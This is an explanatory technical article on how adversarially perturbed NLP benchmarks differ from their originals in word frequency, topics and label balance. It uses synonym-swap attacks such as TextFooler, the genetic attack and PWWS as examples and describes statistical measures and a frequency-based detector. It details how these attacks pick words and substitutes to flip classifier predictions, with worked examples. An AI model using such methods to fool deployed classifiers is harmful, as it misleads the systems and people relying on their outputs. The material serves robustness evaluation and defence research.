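# How adversarially perturbed benchmark datasets differ from their originals in words, topics and labels

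## What a perturbed benchmark is and where differences can enter

A benchmark in natural language processing is a fixed collection of test items, each a text with a recorded label, the answer stored as correct. Researchers score a model by its accuracy, the share of items on which its output matches the recorded label. To test robustness, they edit the texts in this original set and score the model again on the resulting perturbed set. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original set minus the accuracy on the perturbed set. Researchers usually read a large drop as a sign that the model is fragile, meaning that it relied on particular wordings and failed when they changed.

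That reading assumes that the two sets differ only in the way the editor intended, but they often differ in other ways too. The edited texts may contain rarer words. The remaining items may cover different topics or have different proportions of each label, and some recorded labels may no longer be correct. Any of these differences could lower a score. The question still matters because researchers continue to build such tests. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service that offers 68 kinds of text edit for building them, and cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which one kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

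Most of the evidence comes from four tasks. Sentiment analysis classifies a text, typically a film review, as positive or negative. The standard dataset is IMDb, with 50,000 reviews. Natural language inference (NLI) takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false given the premise (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The main NLI datasets are SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MultiNLI, which mixes genres. Fact verification classifies a claim as supported or refuted by a piece of evidence. The fourth task is solving maths word problems, which are short stories with a numerical answer, such as the 8,500 grade-school problems in GSM8K.

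### Two items before and after an edit

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early synonym-swap attack, which replaces words with others meant to have the same meaning. One film review in the paper begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." A small neural network trained on IMDb correctly labelled it negative, with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The network then labelled the review positive, with 59.8% confidence, although a human reader would still recognise it as negative.

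In their NLI example, swapping one word changed the model's prediction. The premise describes a runner in purple who strives for the finish line, and the hypothesis says that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The model predicted entailment with 86% confidence. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis, it predicted contradiction with 43% confidence. The true label, meaning the answer that careful human readers give to the edited text, is presumably still entailment, but this is a little less certain than in the film review because someone can run for a finish line without being in a race.

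### How an attack builds a set

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, break an attack into four components. A goal function defines success, usually as any wrong output. A transformation proposes edits, constraints reject some of them, and a search method decides which of the rest to try. Applied to a dataset, the process runs like this:

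1. Take an item that the target model (the model whose errors guide the choice of edits) gets right. Skip the items it gets wrong, since the attack has nothing to break there.
2. List candidate replacements for the words in the text.
3. Throw out candidates that fail the constraints, for instance because they change the part of speech.
4. Try the remaining candidates and query the model each time, until its output turns wrong or the options run out.
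5. Keep the edited text if the attack succeeded.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows how much the target model steers the result. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the importance of a word $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

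where $F_Y$ is the model's score for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion flips the output, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" and starts with the most important word that remains. It looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space, a numerical map on which words of similar meaning lie close together, and keeps those with the same part of speech that leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original. If one of these flips the output, the attack is over. Otherwise TextFooler inserts the word that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

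The replaced words are therefore content words that one particular model relied on to predict the label, not a random sample of the text. To measure the effect of this selection, Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random and kept the replacement step unchanged. Their target was BERT, a leading language model at the time but now a historical one.

| BERT's accuracy (%) | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI |
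|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Words picked at random | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Words picked by importance | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

The drop is 13 to 30 points when the replaced words are chosen at random, compared with 75 to 85 when they are chosen by rank. The smaller drop probably still overstates the effect of a blind synonym swap, because the replacement step used BERT to find the most damaging synonym.

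Alzantot and colleagues' attack instead picks a word with a probability proportional to its number of close neighbours in the embedding space, so words with many near-synonyms are picked more often. It keeps 60 edited versions of a text and recombines the most damaging ones for up to 20 rounds, changing at most 20% of the words in a review or 25% in an NLI item. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the NLI pairs. They attribute the lower NLI rate to the short hypotheses in SNLI, which average nine words and leave little room for edits.

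TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives results for a typo-inserting attack run on 200 film reviews. The target model had already misclassified 43 of them, and the attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157. The success rate is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. A test set built only from the successful attacks would cover 128 of the original 200 items, and the target model would score zero on it because every item was chosen for fooling that model. Only some of this difficulty carries over to other models. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDb reviews that had fooled an older type of network, it got 87.9% right, but it got only 59.3% right on SNLI pairs that had fooled a different model.

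### Edits applied by rule or template

Many perturbed sets are built without attacking a model. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, appended the words "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of every item in the MultiNLI development set. The clause is always true, so adding it does not change the hypothesis's logical relation to the premise. They kept every item, whether it was hard or easy for a model.

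Models can still influence such a set indirectly. Before writing their rules, Naik and colleagues studied 100 errors that the best available model made on each half of the development data, and found that words like "no" and "not" pushed it towards predicting contradiction. The model's weaknesses guided the choice of what to test but did not determine which items ended up in the set.

A template is a sentence with slots to fill. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) generate test sentences from patterns such as a negation, a positive verb and a thing ("I didn't love the food"), filling the slots with every combination from prepared word lists. Templates can also come from benchmark items. GSM-Symbolic turns the names and numbers in GSM8K problems into parameters and uses a stored solution procedure to compute each new answer (*LPDS*, 2026).

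### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

All the synonym swaps above are label-preserving edits. The correct answer is supposed to stay the same, so the perturbed item keeps the original's recorded label. A label-changing edit is meant to change the answer, so the item needs a new label. Ribeiro and colleagues divide their tests the same way. An invariance test might, for example, change the city in a complaint about an airline, and the model passes if its output stays the same. A directional test adds "You are lame." to the complaint, and the model passes if the sentiment it predicts does not become more positive.

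Researchers have mostly relied on people to make edits that change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to 8 stars and a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one. Another worked on a pair whose premise described an older man with glasses, and changed the hypothesis from "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts on each dataset make the edits. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and changing this to "before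 she was picked" reverses the order of the two events. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, and they kept models out of the editing because using a model can bias the data towards that model's failures.

The two kinds of edit can affect different properties. Applying label-preserving edits to every item cannot change the label balance (the share of items with each label), but an inherited label may be wrong. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the premise says that a kid in a red hat is running, which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing the hypothesis to "a girl is running" makes the correct label neutral, but the dataset still records entailment. The edited item is therefore invalid, because a valid item must have a correct recorded label and acceptable language.

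Edits that change labels can also change the label balance. In another test, Naik and colleagues replaced a word in a MultiNLI sentence with its antonym, paired the result with the original sentence, and labeled every pair a contradiction. A model that always answers "contradiction" scores 100% on that set. Some of the labels are also questionable. In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators agreed with the recorded label on 86.

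### Where differences enter

A statistical difference between an original set and its perturbed version can enter at four places.

The obvious source of differences is the edit itself. A rule that appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, for example, puts the word "not" in every hypothesis. It doesn't change the topics or labels, since the underlying items are the same.

Differences can also enter through the selection of items. An attack drops the items that the target model already got wrong and, if only successes are kept, those on which the attack failed. Neither loss is random. On a dataset of real and fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model mistake a real article for a fake one and much harder to do the reverse, so a set of only successful attacks would lean towards real articles. Selection can also happen before any editing. Kaushik and colleagues left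 out the longest 20% of the IMDb reviews to keep the work manageable.

People then filter or relabel the perturbed examples. Kaushik and colleagues had three further workers check each revised NLI pair and kept only the pairs with valid revisions for every target label, discarding about 9% of the data. Checks like these remove wrong labels and probably ambiguous items too. That would leave the perturbed set with clearer answers than the original, which didn't go through the same check.

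Finally, some sets contain newly written template items that have no counterpart in the original. Naik and colleagues wanted to test numerical reasoning, but MultiNLI contained few quantities, so they took 2,500 premises from a collection of algebra problems and used rules to generate 7,596 pairs. The best model scored 74.2% on MultiNLI and 21.2% on these pairs, but the two sets use unrelated texts, so the reasoning required is only one of the differences between them. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines all four causes in one benchmark.

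The later sections discuss these causes in turn, starting with the edit, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better synonym list does not correct a skewed selection of items.

### Which differences matter

A perturbed benchmark always differs from its original in some way. Two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable without being identical, as TextAttack notes. With enough items, a statistical test will detect even a trivial change. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats perturbed sets as one case of distribution shift. It separates a shift in the inputs, $P_0(X) \neq \tilde{P}(X)$, from a shift in the labels, $P_0(Y) \neq \tilde{P}(Y)$, where $P_0$ describes the original data and $\tilde{P}$ the new data. Finding that one of these inequalities holds does not show that the difference is large enough to matter.

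The direction of a difference matters, as do its size and whether it could cause errors without the weakness that the test was meant to expose. Direction alone can raise a suspicion that the difference contributes to a drop in scores, as when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are larger than those in the original problems. Size limits how much of the drop the difference could explain. Suppose a model classifies 95% of positive reviews and 85% of negative ones correctly. It scores 90% on a balanced set and 87% on a set with four negative reviews for every positive one, even though nobody has edited a word. A shift in label balance of that size could account for a drop of three points, but not forty.

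It is harder to establish whether a difference could cause the errors alone, because that depends on the model's training as well as on the data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) point out in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* that a test set may be hard because it targets something current models cannot do, or because it exploits blind spots in a particular model's training data. The accuracy drop can look the same in both cases.

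## How to measure the difference between two versions of a dataset

How large a difference looks depends a good deal on the measure used. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to compare whole datasets, and *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Categorical Datasets* (2026) adds simulations for categorical data. For perturbed benchmarks, simpler measures of one property at a time are usually more useful, because an overall distance shows that something changed but not whether it was the words or the labels.

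### Words

The most direct measure of rarity is the mean log frequency of the words in a text:

$$\bar{\phi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln c(w_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text and $c(w_i)$ is the number of times the word $w_i$ occurs in the model's training data. Word counts range over several orders of magnitude, so without the logarithm the average would mostly reflect words like "the". The logarithm also turns ratios into differences. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) includes a film review in which an attack changed "old" to "ancient". The log frequencies are 8.03 and 5.06, or about 3,100 and 160 occurrences in the training reviews. The difference of 2.97 means that "ancient" is about 20 times rarer. When a model's training data are not public, researchers have to count words in another corpus, which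 gives only an approximation.

The formula fails for words that never occur in the training data, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this, but it is clearer to report the share of unseen words separately, as $N_0/N$, where $N_0$ is the number of unseen words in the text. Mozes and colleagues calculate their averages both with and without unseen substitutes, to check that unseen words do not account for the whole difference.

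The type-token ratio measures the variety of words in a text. It is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" has 10 types and 12 tokens, so its ratio is 0.83. The attack described earlier replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, which raised the ratio to 11/12, or 0.92.

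The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The number of types in a text of $N$ words grows roughly as $N^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7 and a perturbed set keeps 128 of 200 reviews of similar length. Its ratio will be about 14% higher than the original's even if the wording of those reviews is unchanged. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) mentions one remedy, a moving average of the ratio over stretches of text. *PSI-Bench* (2026) uses another, the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72. It applies this measure only to texts of at least 100 words because the measure is unstable on shorter ones, so a nine-word SNLI hypothesis is far too short.

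To compare two vocabularies in full, let $p$ and $q$ list each word's share of all the words in the two sets. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$D(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is. If the sets use words in the same proportions, mixing them adds no unpredictability and $D$ is 0. If they have no words in common, $D$ is 1. In between, it is the average information, in bits, that one randomly drawn word gives about which set it came from.

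Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, explain that the divergence equals the share of tokens replaced if some words disappear from a text and entirely new words take over their exact frequencies. Replacing one token in 20 this way would give a divergence of 0.05. Real synonym swaps should give less, since most substitutes already occur elsewhere in the dataset.

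Gerlach and colleagues also show that two random samples from the same source have a divergence above zero on average, because some rare words appear in only one of them. This bias shrinks slowly as the samples grow. It arises when the perturbed set is missing some of the original items, and a sensible baseline is then the divergence between the whole original set and a random subset of the same size as the perturbed set. If the perturbed set contains every original item, the bias does not arise, because unedited text would give identical counts.

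Comparing only the lists of words is riskier. The Jaccard distance is one minus the share of the combined vocabulary that both sets contain. In *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, Shade and Altmann (2023) proved that this distance stays above zero for texts of unequal length, however long they are, even if both come from the same source. By their formula, the distance between the 128 reviews and the full 200 would be at least 0.15 with $\beta$ at 0.7. In their experiments, the Jensen-Shannon divergence performed well when lengths differed.

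### A large change in a few words

Suppose an attack replaces one word in 20, and the log frequency of each substitute is 2.5 lower than that of the word it replaces. Since $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, the substitutes are about 12 times rarer. The other 19 words stay the same, so the mean log frequency over all words falls by only $2.5/20 = 0.125$.

An effect size puts such a fall in proportion to the natural spread of the data. Cohen's $d$ is the difference of means divided by the standard deviation. Assume a standard deviation of 2.5 per word, which fits the range of 1.9 to 2.8 that Mozes and colleagues report for replaced words and their substitutes in attacks on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The same edit then has three quite different effect sizes:

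| Unit of comparison | Mean fall | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words and their substitutes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Averages of 100-word reviews | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All words in the text | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

The effect size of 1.0 describes the replacement rule and is large by the usual convention, in which 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. It is the right figure for comparing two attacks or deciding whether a synonym list needs work. It would be misleading as a description of the dataset, because 95% of the words are unchanged.

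The value of 0.05 suggests that the dataset's overall vocabulary has hardly changed. The true figure is probably even lower, because the distribution over all words includes very common ones such as "the". But this value cannot rule out that rare words cause the errors. A classifier may rely on a handful of words in a review, and an attack like TextFooler replaces those words.

A model receives one review at a time, so the review is often the natural unit. If the words in a review varied independently, the average over a 100-word review would have a standard deviation of $2.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.25$, which gives an effect size of 0.5. With the same share of words replaced, the effect size for 400-word reviews would be 1.0. An effect size is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless its unit is stated.

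### Topics and meaning

Topic models describe what texts are about. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), learns a fixed number of topics from a collection of texts. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each text is a mixture of topics. A review might be 70% one topic, with words like "war" and "soldier", and 30% another, with words like "script" and "dialogue". To compare two versions of a dataset, one can average the mixtures over all items in each version and compare the resulting topic proportions.

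The same topic model has to be applied to both sets, because a second run would learn different topics. Under a topic model, the distance between two texts also depends on the rest of the collection, which is why Shade and Altmann left topic models out of their comparison. LDA works only from words, so a synonym swap can move a review to another topic even though its subject is the same. It is therefore safer to test whether an attack favours certain subjects by running the topic model on the unedited versions of the items in the perturbed set.

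Text embeddings are less sensitive to the exact choice of words. They work like the word embeddings that TextFooler uses, but give each whole text its own list of numbers (a vector). Shade and Altmann used one with 384 numbers per text. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the angular distance is

$$D_A(u,v) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

The distance between two embedding vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Shade and Altmann tested how well a range of distance measures separate books by author, subject and period. Embeddings did better on shorter texts, so they may suit benchmark items. On datasets built with TextFooler, however, a small distance is partly due to the attack itself, which filters its edits by sentence similarity.

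The maximum mean discrepancy is a common way to compare whole sets of embeddings. It takes the average similarity between items within each set, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between items from different sets. The result is near zero when items resemble the other set as much as their own.

### Labels

Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of label $k$ in the original and perturbed sets. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

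$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Half the sum of the absolute differences between two datasets' label shares is the share of items in one dataset that would need a different label for both to have the same label balance. For example, moving from a balanced set of reviews to one with four negative reviews for every positive one gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. Stolte and colleagues omit the half, so their values are twice as large.

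Total variation also limits how much a shift in label balance can change a model's accuracy. If the model's accuracy within each label stays the same, its overall accuracy cannot change by more than $TV$ times the gap between its accuracy on its best and worst labels. With a $TV$ of 0.3 and a gap of ten points, as in the earlier example (95% and 85%), the limit is three points.

The chi-square test estimates whether chance could have produced a difference in label counts. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a study of methods for detecting shifts in data, use it to compare the labels that a classifier assigns to two sets. The statistic is

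$$X^2 = \sum_{s,k}\frac{(n_{sk}-e_{sk})^2}{e_{sk}}$$

where the sum runs over both sets and all labels, $n_{sk}$ is the number of items in set $s$ with label $k$, and $e_{sk}$ is the number one would expect if both sets had the same balance. Take 1,000 original reviews, half of them negative, and 1,000 separately drawn reviews of which 530 are negative. The expected number of negatives is 515 in each set, and $X^2$ is 1.8. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 18% of the time.

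The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, so it equals that label's share of the dataset. It rises from 50% to 80% in the set with four negatives for every positive, so an accuracy of 80% there may reflect no skill. None of these measures can show whether the recorded labels are correct, which human readers have to check.

### Why pairs matter

Most of the methods that Stolte and colleagues review assume that all the items are independent of one another. A perturbed set breaks this assumption, since each edited item is nearly a copy of its original. A paired test makes use of the link. It takes the difference $d_i$ between each edited item and its own original, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

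$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. An absolute value above about 2 is conventionally significant.

For 20 of the 100-word reviews from the dilution example, an unpaired test compares the fall of 0.125 with the variation between reviews, which is unrelated to the edit. The standard error is $0.25\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.079$, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors and the test does not detect it. A paired test compares each review with its own edited version, so that variation cancels out. If the falls for individual swaps have a standard deviation of 2.5, the change in a review's average after five swaps has a standard deviation of about 0.056. The standard error is then 0.0125, and the fall is 10 standard errors.

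Unpaired comparisons can also miss a change, however large the sample. Suppose an edit turns 10% of the items from entailment into contradiction and another 10% from contradiction into entailment. The label shares stay the same, so total variation and chi-square are both zero, even though one label in five has changed. A table of each item's label before and after the edit would show these changes.

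Pairing has a blind spot of its own, because items that dropped out have no edited partner. Let $O$ be the full original set, $S$ the originals whose edited versions made it into the perturbed set, and $\tilde{S}$ those edited versions. For any average $m$,

$$m(\tilde{S}) - m(O) = \big[m(\tilde{S}) - m(S)\big] + \big[m(S) - m(O)\big]$$

The bracket with $\tilde{S}$ measures the effect of the edit and requires a paired test. The other bracket measures the effect of selection by comparing the originals that survived with those that did not. These are separate items, so an unpaired test is appropriate. Template items with no original also allow only unpaired comparisons. If one original has several edited versions, those versions are not independent, and one can average them first or use mixed-effects regression, which models their shared origin.

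### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

All these measures require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a method that leaves this to a classifier:

1. Label every item from one set 0 and every item from the other set 1.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
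3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict which set an item came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

If the two sets have the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have an accuracy close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ held-out items. With 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of a difference. The accuracy is easy to interpret, and the classifier's features help show how the sets differ. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared categories of machine learning papers, the features that distinguished Bayesian inference papers included "markov" and "carlo".

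A classifier can distinguish two versions of a dataset with high accuracy even when the difference is unimportant. In one study, classifiers could tell real photographs from computer-generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked, because those images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. Similarly, a classifier could spot every NLI item that ends in "and false is not true" and reveal nothing else about the set.

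An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets are alike either, because the classifier may be too weak or the sample too small. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments with images, this kind of test detected 21% of the artificial shifts with 100 samples and 67% with 10,000. Stolte and colleagues cite a critique by Rosenblatt and colleagues, who found that accuracy-based tests can miss differences that conventional tests detect, partly because splitting the data wastes some of it.

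When a classifier is trained to tell original examples from edited ones, each original and its edited version should go into the same part of the train/test split. Otherwise a classifier that memorises the original will label the edited version as original too, which can push accuracy below 50%. Even when pairs are kept together, the two predictions in a pair are not independent, so the standard formula for chance does not quite apply. A better baseline comes from randomly swapping the "original" and "edited" labels within pairs and repeating the test many times.

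### Why a tiny p-value says little

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets had the same distribution. It is odd to calculate one for an edited dataset, because somebody changed the words on purpose, so the hypothesis of no difference is already known to be false.

For two equal samples of $n$ independent words, the test statistic is roughly $d\sqrt{n/2}$. The whole-text effect size of 0.05 gives a statistic of 1.1 with 1,000 words per set, which is not significant, and 35 with a million, which is highly significant. Significance also depends on sample size in the label example. With 10,000 reviews per set instead of 1,000, a share of 53% negatives gives an $X^2$ of 18 and a p-value of about 0.00002. The total variation is still 0.03, which is enough to change the accuracy of the model with a ten-point gap by 0.3 points.

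Mozes and colleagues use Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. For one attack on RoBERTa, the factor was above $10^{5182}$ on IMDb and above $10^{600}$ on SST-2, a set of much shorter film review texts, but the effect sizes were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.9. The Bayes factors probably differ so much because more words were replaced in the long IMDb reviews. A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than either statistic, since more data only make it narrower.

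A highly significant difference can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues compared the training and test images of the digit 6 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The training sixes lean slightly to the right. They then took the test images that one classifier most confidently identified as test images and measured how accurately an ordinary digit classifier labelled them. By this measure, the shift did not reduce accuracy.

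## Synonym swaps and the fall in word frequency

Synonym swaps tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues measured this tendency on 2,000 reviews from the IMDb test set and all 1,821 items of the SST-2 test set. They compared four ways of making the swaps:

- Random swaps pick words at random and replace each with a random synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
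- Prioritised swaps also pick words at random, but use the WordNet synonym that most lowers the target model's confidence in the correct label.
- The genetic attack is the one by Alzantot and colleagues, which looks for candidates in an embedding space.
- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for each word, then ranks the words by that damage and by how much the model relies on them.

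The table gives the average log frequency of the replaced words and their substitutes in the sentiment training data. The target model is RoBERTa, which scored 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2 before the edits.

| Dataset and method | Replaced words | Substitutes | Cohen's d | d without unseen words | Accuracy after edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 87.3 |
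| IMDb, prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 41.5 |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 47.7 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 41.0 |
| SST-2, random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 87.2 |
| SST-2, prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 68.9 |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 57.4 |

The substitutes are rarer than the words they replace in every row. On IMDb, the average log frequency (natural log) falls by 2.5 under PWWS, a factor of about 12, and by 4.2 under random swaps, a factor of about 67.

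Words that never occur in the training data explain much of the effect on SST-2. Excluding them reduces the effect sizes there from 0.9–1.4 to 0.4–0.6, but hardly changes those on IMDb. If unseen words count as zero in the average, the means imply that nearly half of the random substitutes were unseen on SST-2, compared with about a quarter on IMDb. SST-2's texts are short, so its training data probably lack many ordinary synonyms. These words were unseen only in the reviews used to train RoBERTa to classify sentiment. RoBERTa had already been trained on a huge amount of other text, which probably contained many of them.

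### Why random swaps lower frequency the most

Random swaps don't use the model, yet they produce the largest fall in word frequency on both datasets. They also reduce model performance the least, lowering RoBERTa's score on IMDb by 6 points, compared with 52 for PWWS. Most of the fall in frequency must therefore come from the list of candidate synonyms, not from the search for model errors.

Random and prioritised swaps allow the cleanest comparison because they pick words in the same way, use the same lists, and differ only in the choice of synonym. Against RoBERTa on IMDb, choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one raises the average from 3.4 to 3.6, so the search makes the substitutes slightly more common, if anything. Against an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network, the search lowers the average from 3.5 to 2.8 and raises the effect size from 1.6 to 2.0. Even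 then, random choice alone produces 4.1 of the total fall of 4.8.

Random synonym swaps tend to lower word frequency. A word picked from running text is likely to be common, because common words make up most of the text, but rare and common synonyms on a list are equally likely to be picked. Suppose that three synonyms occur 1,000, 100 and 10 times in a collection. About 90% of the time, the word being replaced is the most common of the three, so both alternatives are rarer. Averaged over all occurrences, a random swap among the three lowers the natural log of word frequency by 3.1, even when no model is involved. The average change would be zero if the words to replace were picked at random from a dictionary instead of a text.

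Choosing more common synonyms shrinks this fall but cannot remove it. In the same example, an editor who always picked the most common alternative would still lower the log frequency by 1.8 on average, because the original word is usually more common than any of its synonyms.

Word frequency has less room to fall under PWWS and the genetic attack because the words they replace are already rarer. This is probably because the words that decide a review's sentiment are less common than all-purpose words like "make", which WordNet also covers.

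### Detecting swaps by their rarity

Mozes and colleagues turned the frequency gap into a detector, which works as follows:

1. Find every word in the text whose training-set frequency is below a threshold.
2. Replace each one with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on the new text and see how far its confidence in its first answer drops.
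4. Flag the text as perturbed if the drop exceeds a second threshold, set so that the detector flags at most 10% of the unedited validation texts.

In one SST-2 item, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative. The detector changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", and RoBERTa's confidence that the review was positive returned to 99.9%.

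The usual score for a detector is F1, which combines the share of perturbed texts it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For attacks on RoBERTa, Mozes and colleagues report F1 scores of 82.3% to 91.4% on IMDb and 67.7% to 80.3% on SST-2. A competing detector built from two BERT models did worse in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did better in one. Replacing rare words with common synonyms also restored much of the lost accuracy. Under the PWWS attack on IMDb, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%. That doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors, because the common synonym is often the original word.

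The frequency-based detector depends on the attack using rare words. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that it was weaker against attacks with tighter constraints, including a stricter version of TextFooler. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) describes a harder test on news topics, in which the attacks could target the detector as well as the classifier. The detector then had little effect, possibly because the attacks could succeed with common words. If so, these attacks tend to lower word frequency but do not have to do so to succeed.

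In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes that were as frequent as the original words, and the attacks became substantially weaker. They attribute this to the smaller number of candidates, but give no figures. Their result is compatible with the previous one, despite seeming to contradict it, because avoiding rare words leaves far more candidates than matching the frequency of every word. Separating the effect of rarity from the effect of having fewer candidates would require comparing these restricted lists with equally short lists of rarer words.

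### Pairs and longer sequences of words

A swap can also combine ordinary words in an unusual way. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore extended the measurement to n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. They ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack, against BERT and two older networks, using 1,000 test items from IMDb and AG News, a set of news texts sorted by topic. For each text, they averaged the training-set counts of all its n-grams and checked whether the attack had lowered this average. They call such a fall "n-gram frequency descend".

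| Length of sequence | Frequency fell (%) | Unchanged (%) | Frequency rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.27 | 0.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 words | 93.51 | 2.58 | 3.92 |
| 3 words | 87.29 | 10.55 | 2.17 |
| 4 words | 72.56 | 26.24 | 1.21 |

The tendency is strongest for word pairs. In one review, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in the phrase "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is more common in the training data, with 22 occurrences against 6 for "impressed". But the two pairs that "impressed" forms with its neighbors occur 1 and 4 times, while the pairs that "stunning" forms with them never occur. The measure starts to fail for longer sequences because there is too little data. In 97% of the cases where the frequency doesn't change, neither the old sequence nor the new one occurs in the training set.

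These percentages show only the direction of the change, so a text whose average word frequency falls slightly counts as much as one full of obscure words. The averages also use raw counts instead of logarithms. The 91% figure shows that the fall is widespread, but judging its size still requires Cohen's d.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether low frequency is a problem when swaps aren't chosen to cause errors. They used random swaps to make two versions of each IMDb test review, one with a lower n-gram frequency than the original and one with a higher. A small convolutional network was less confident in the correct label on the lower-frequency versions than on the originals, but did about as well on the higher-frequency versions.

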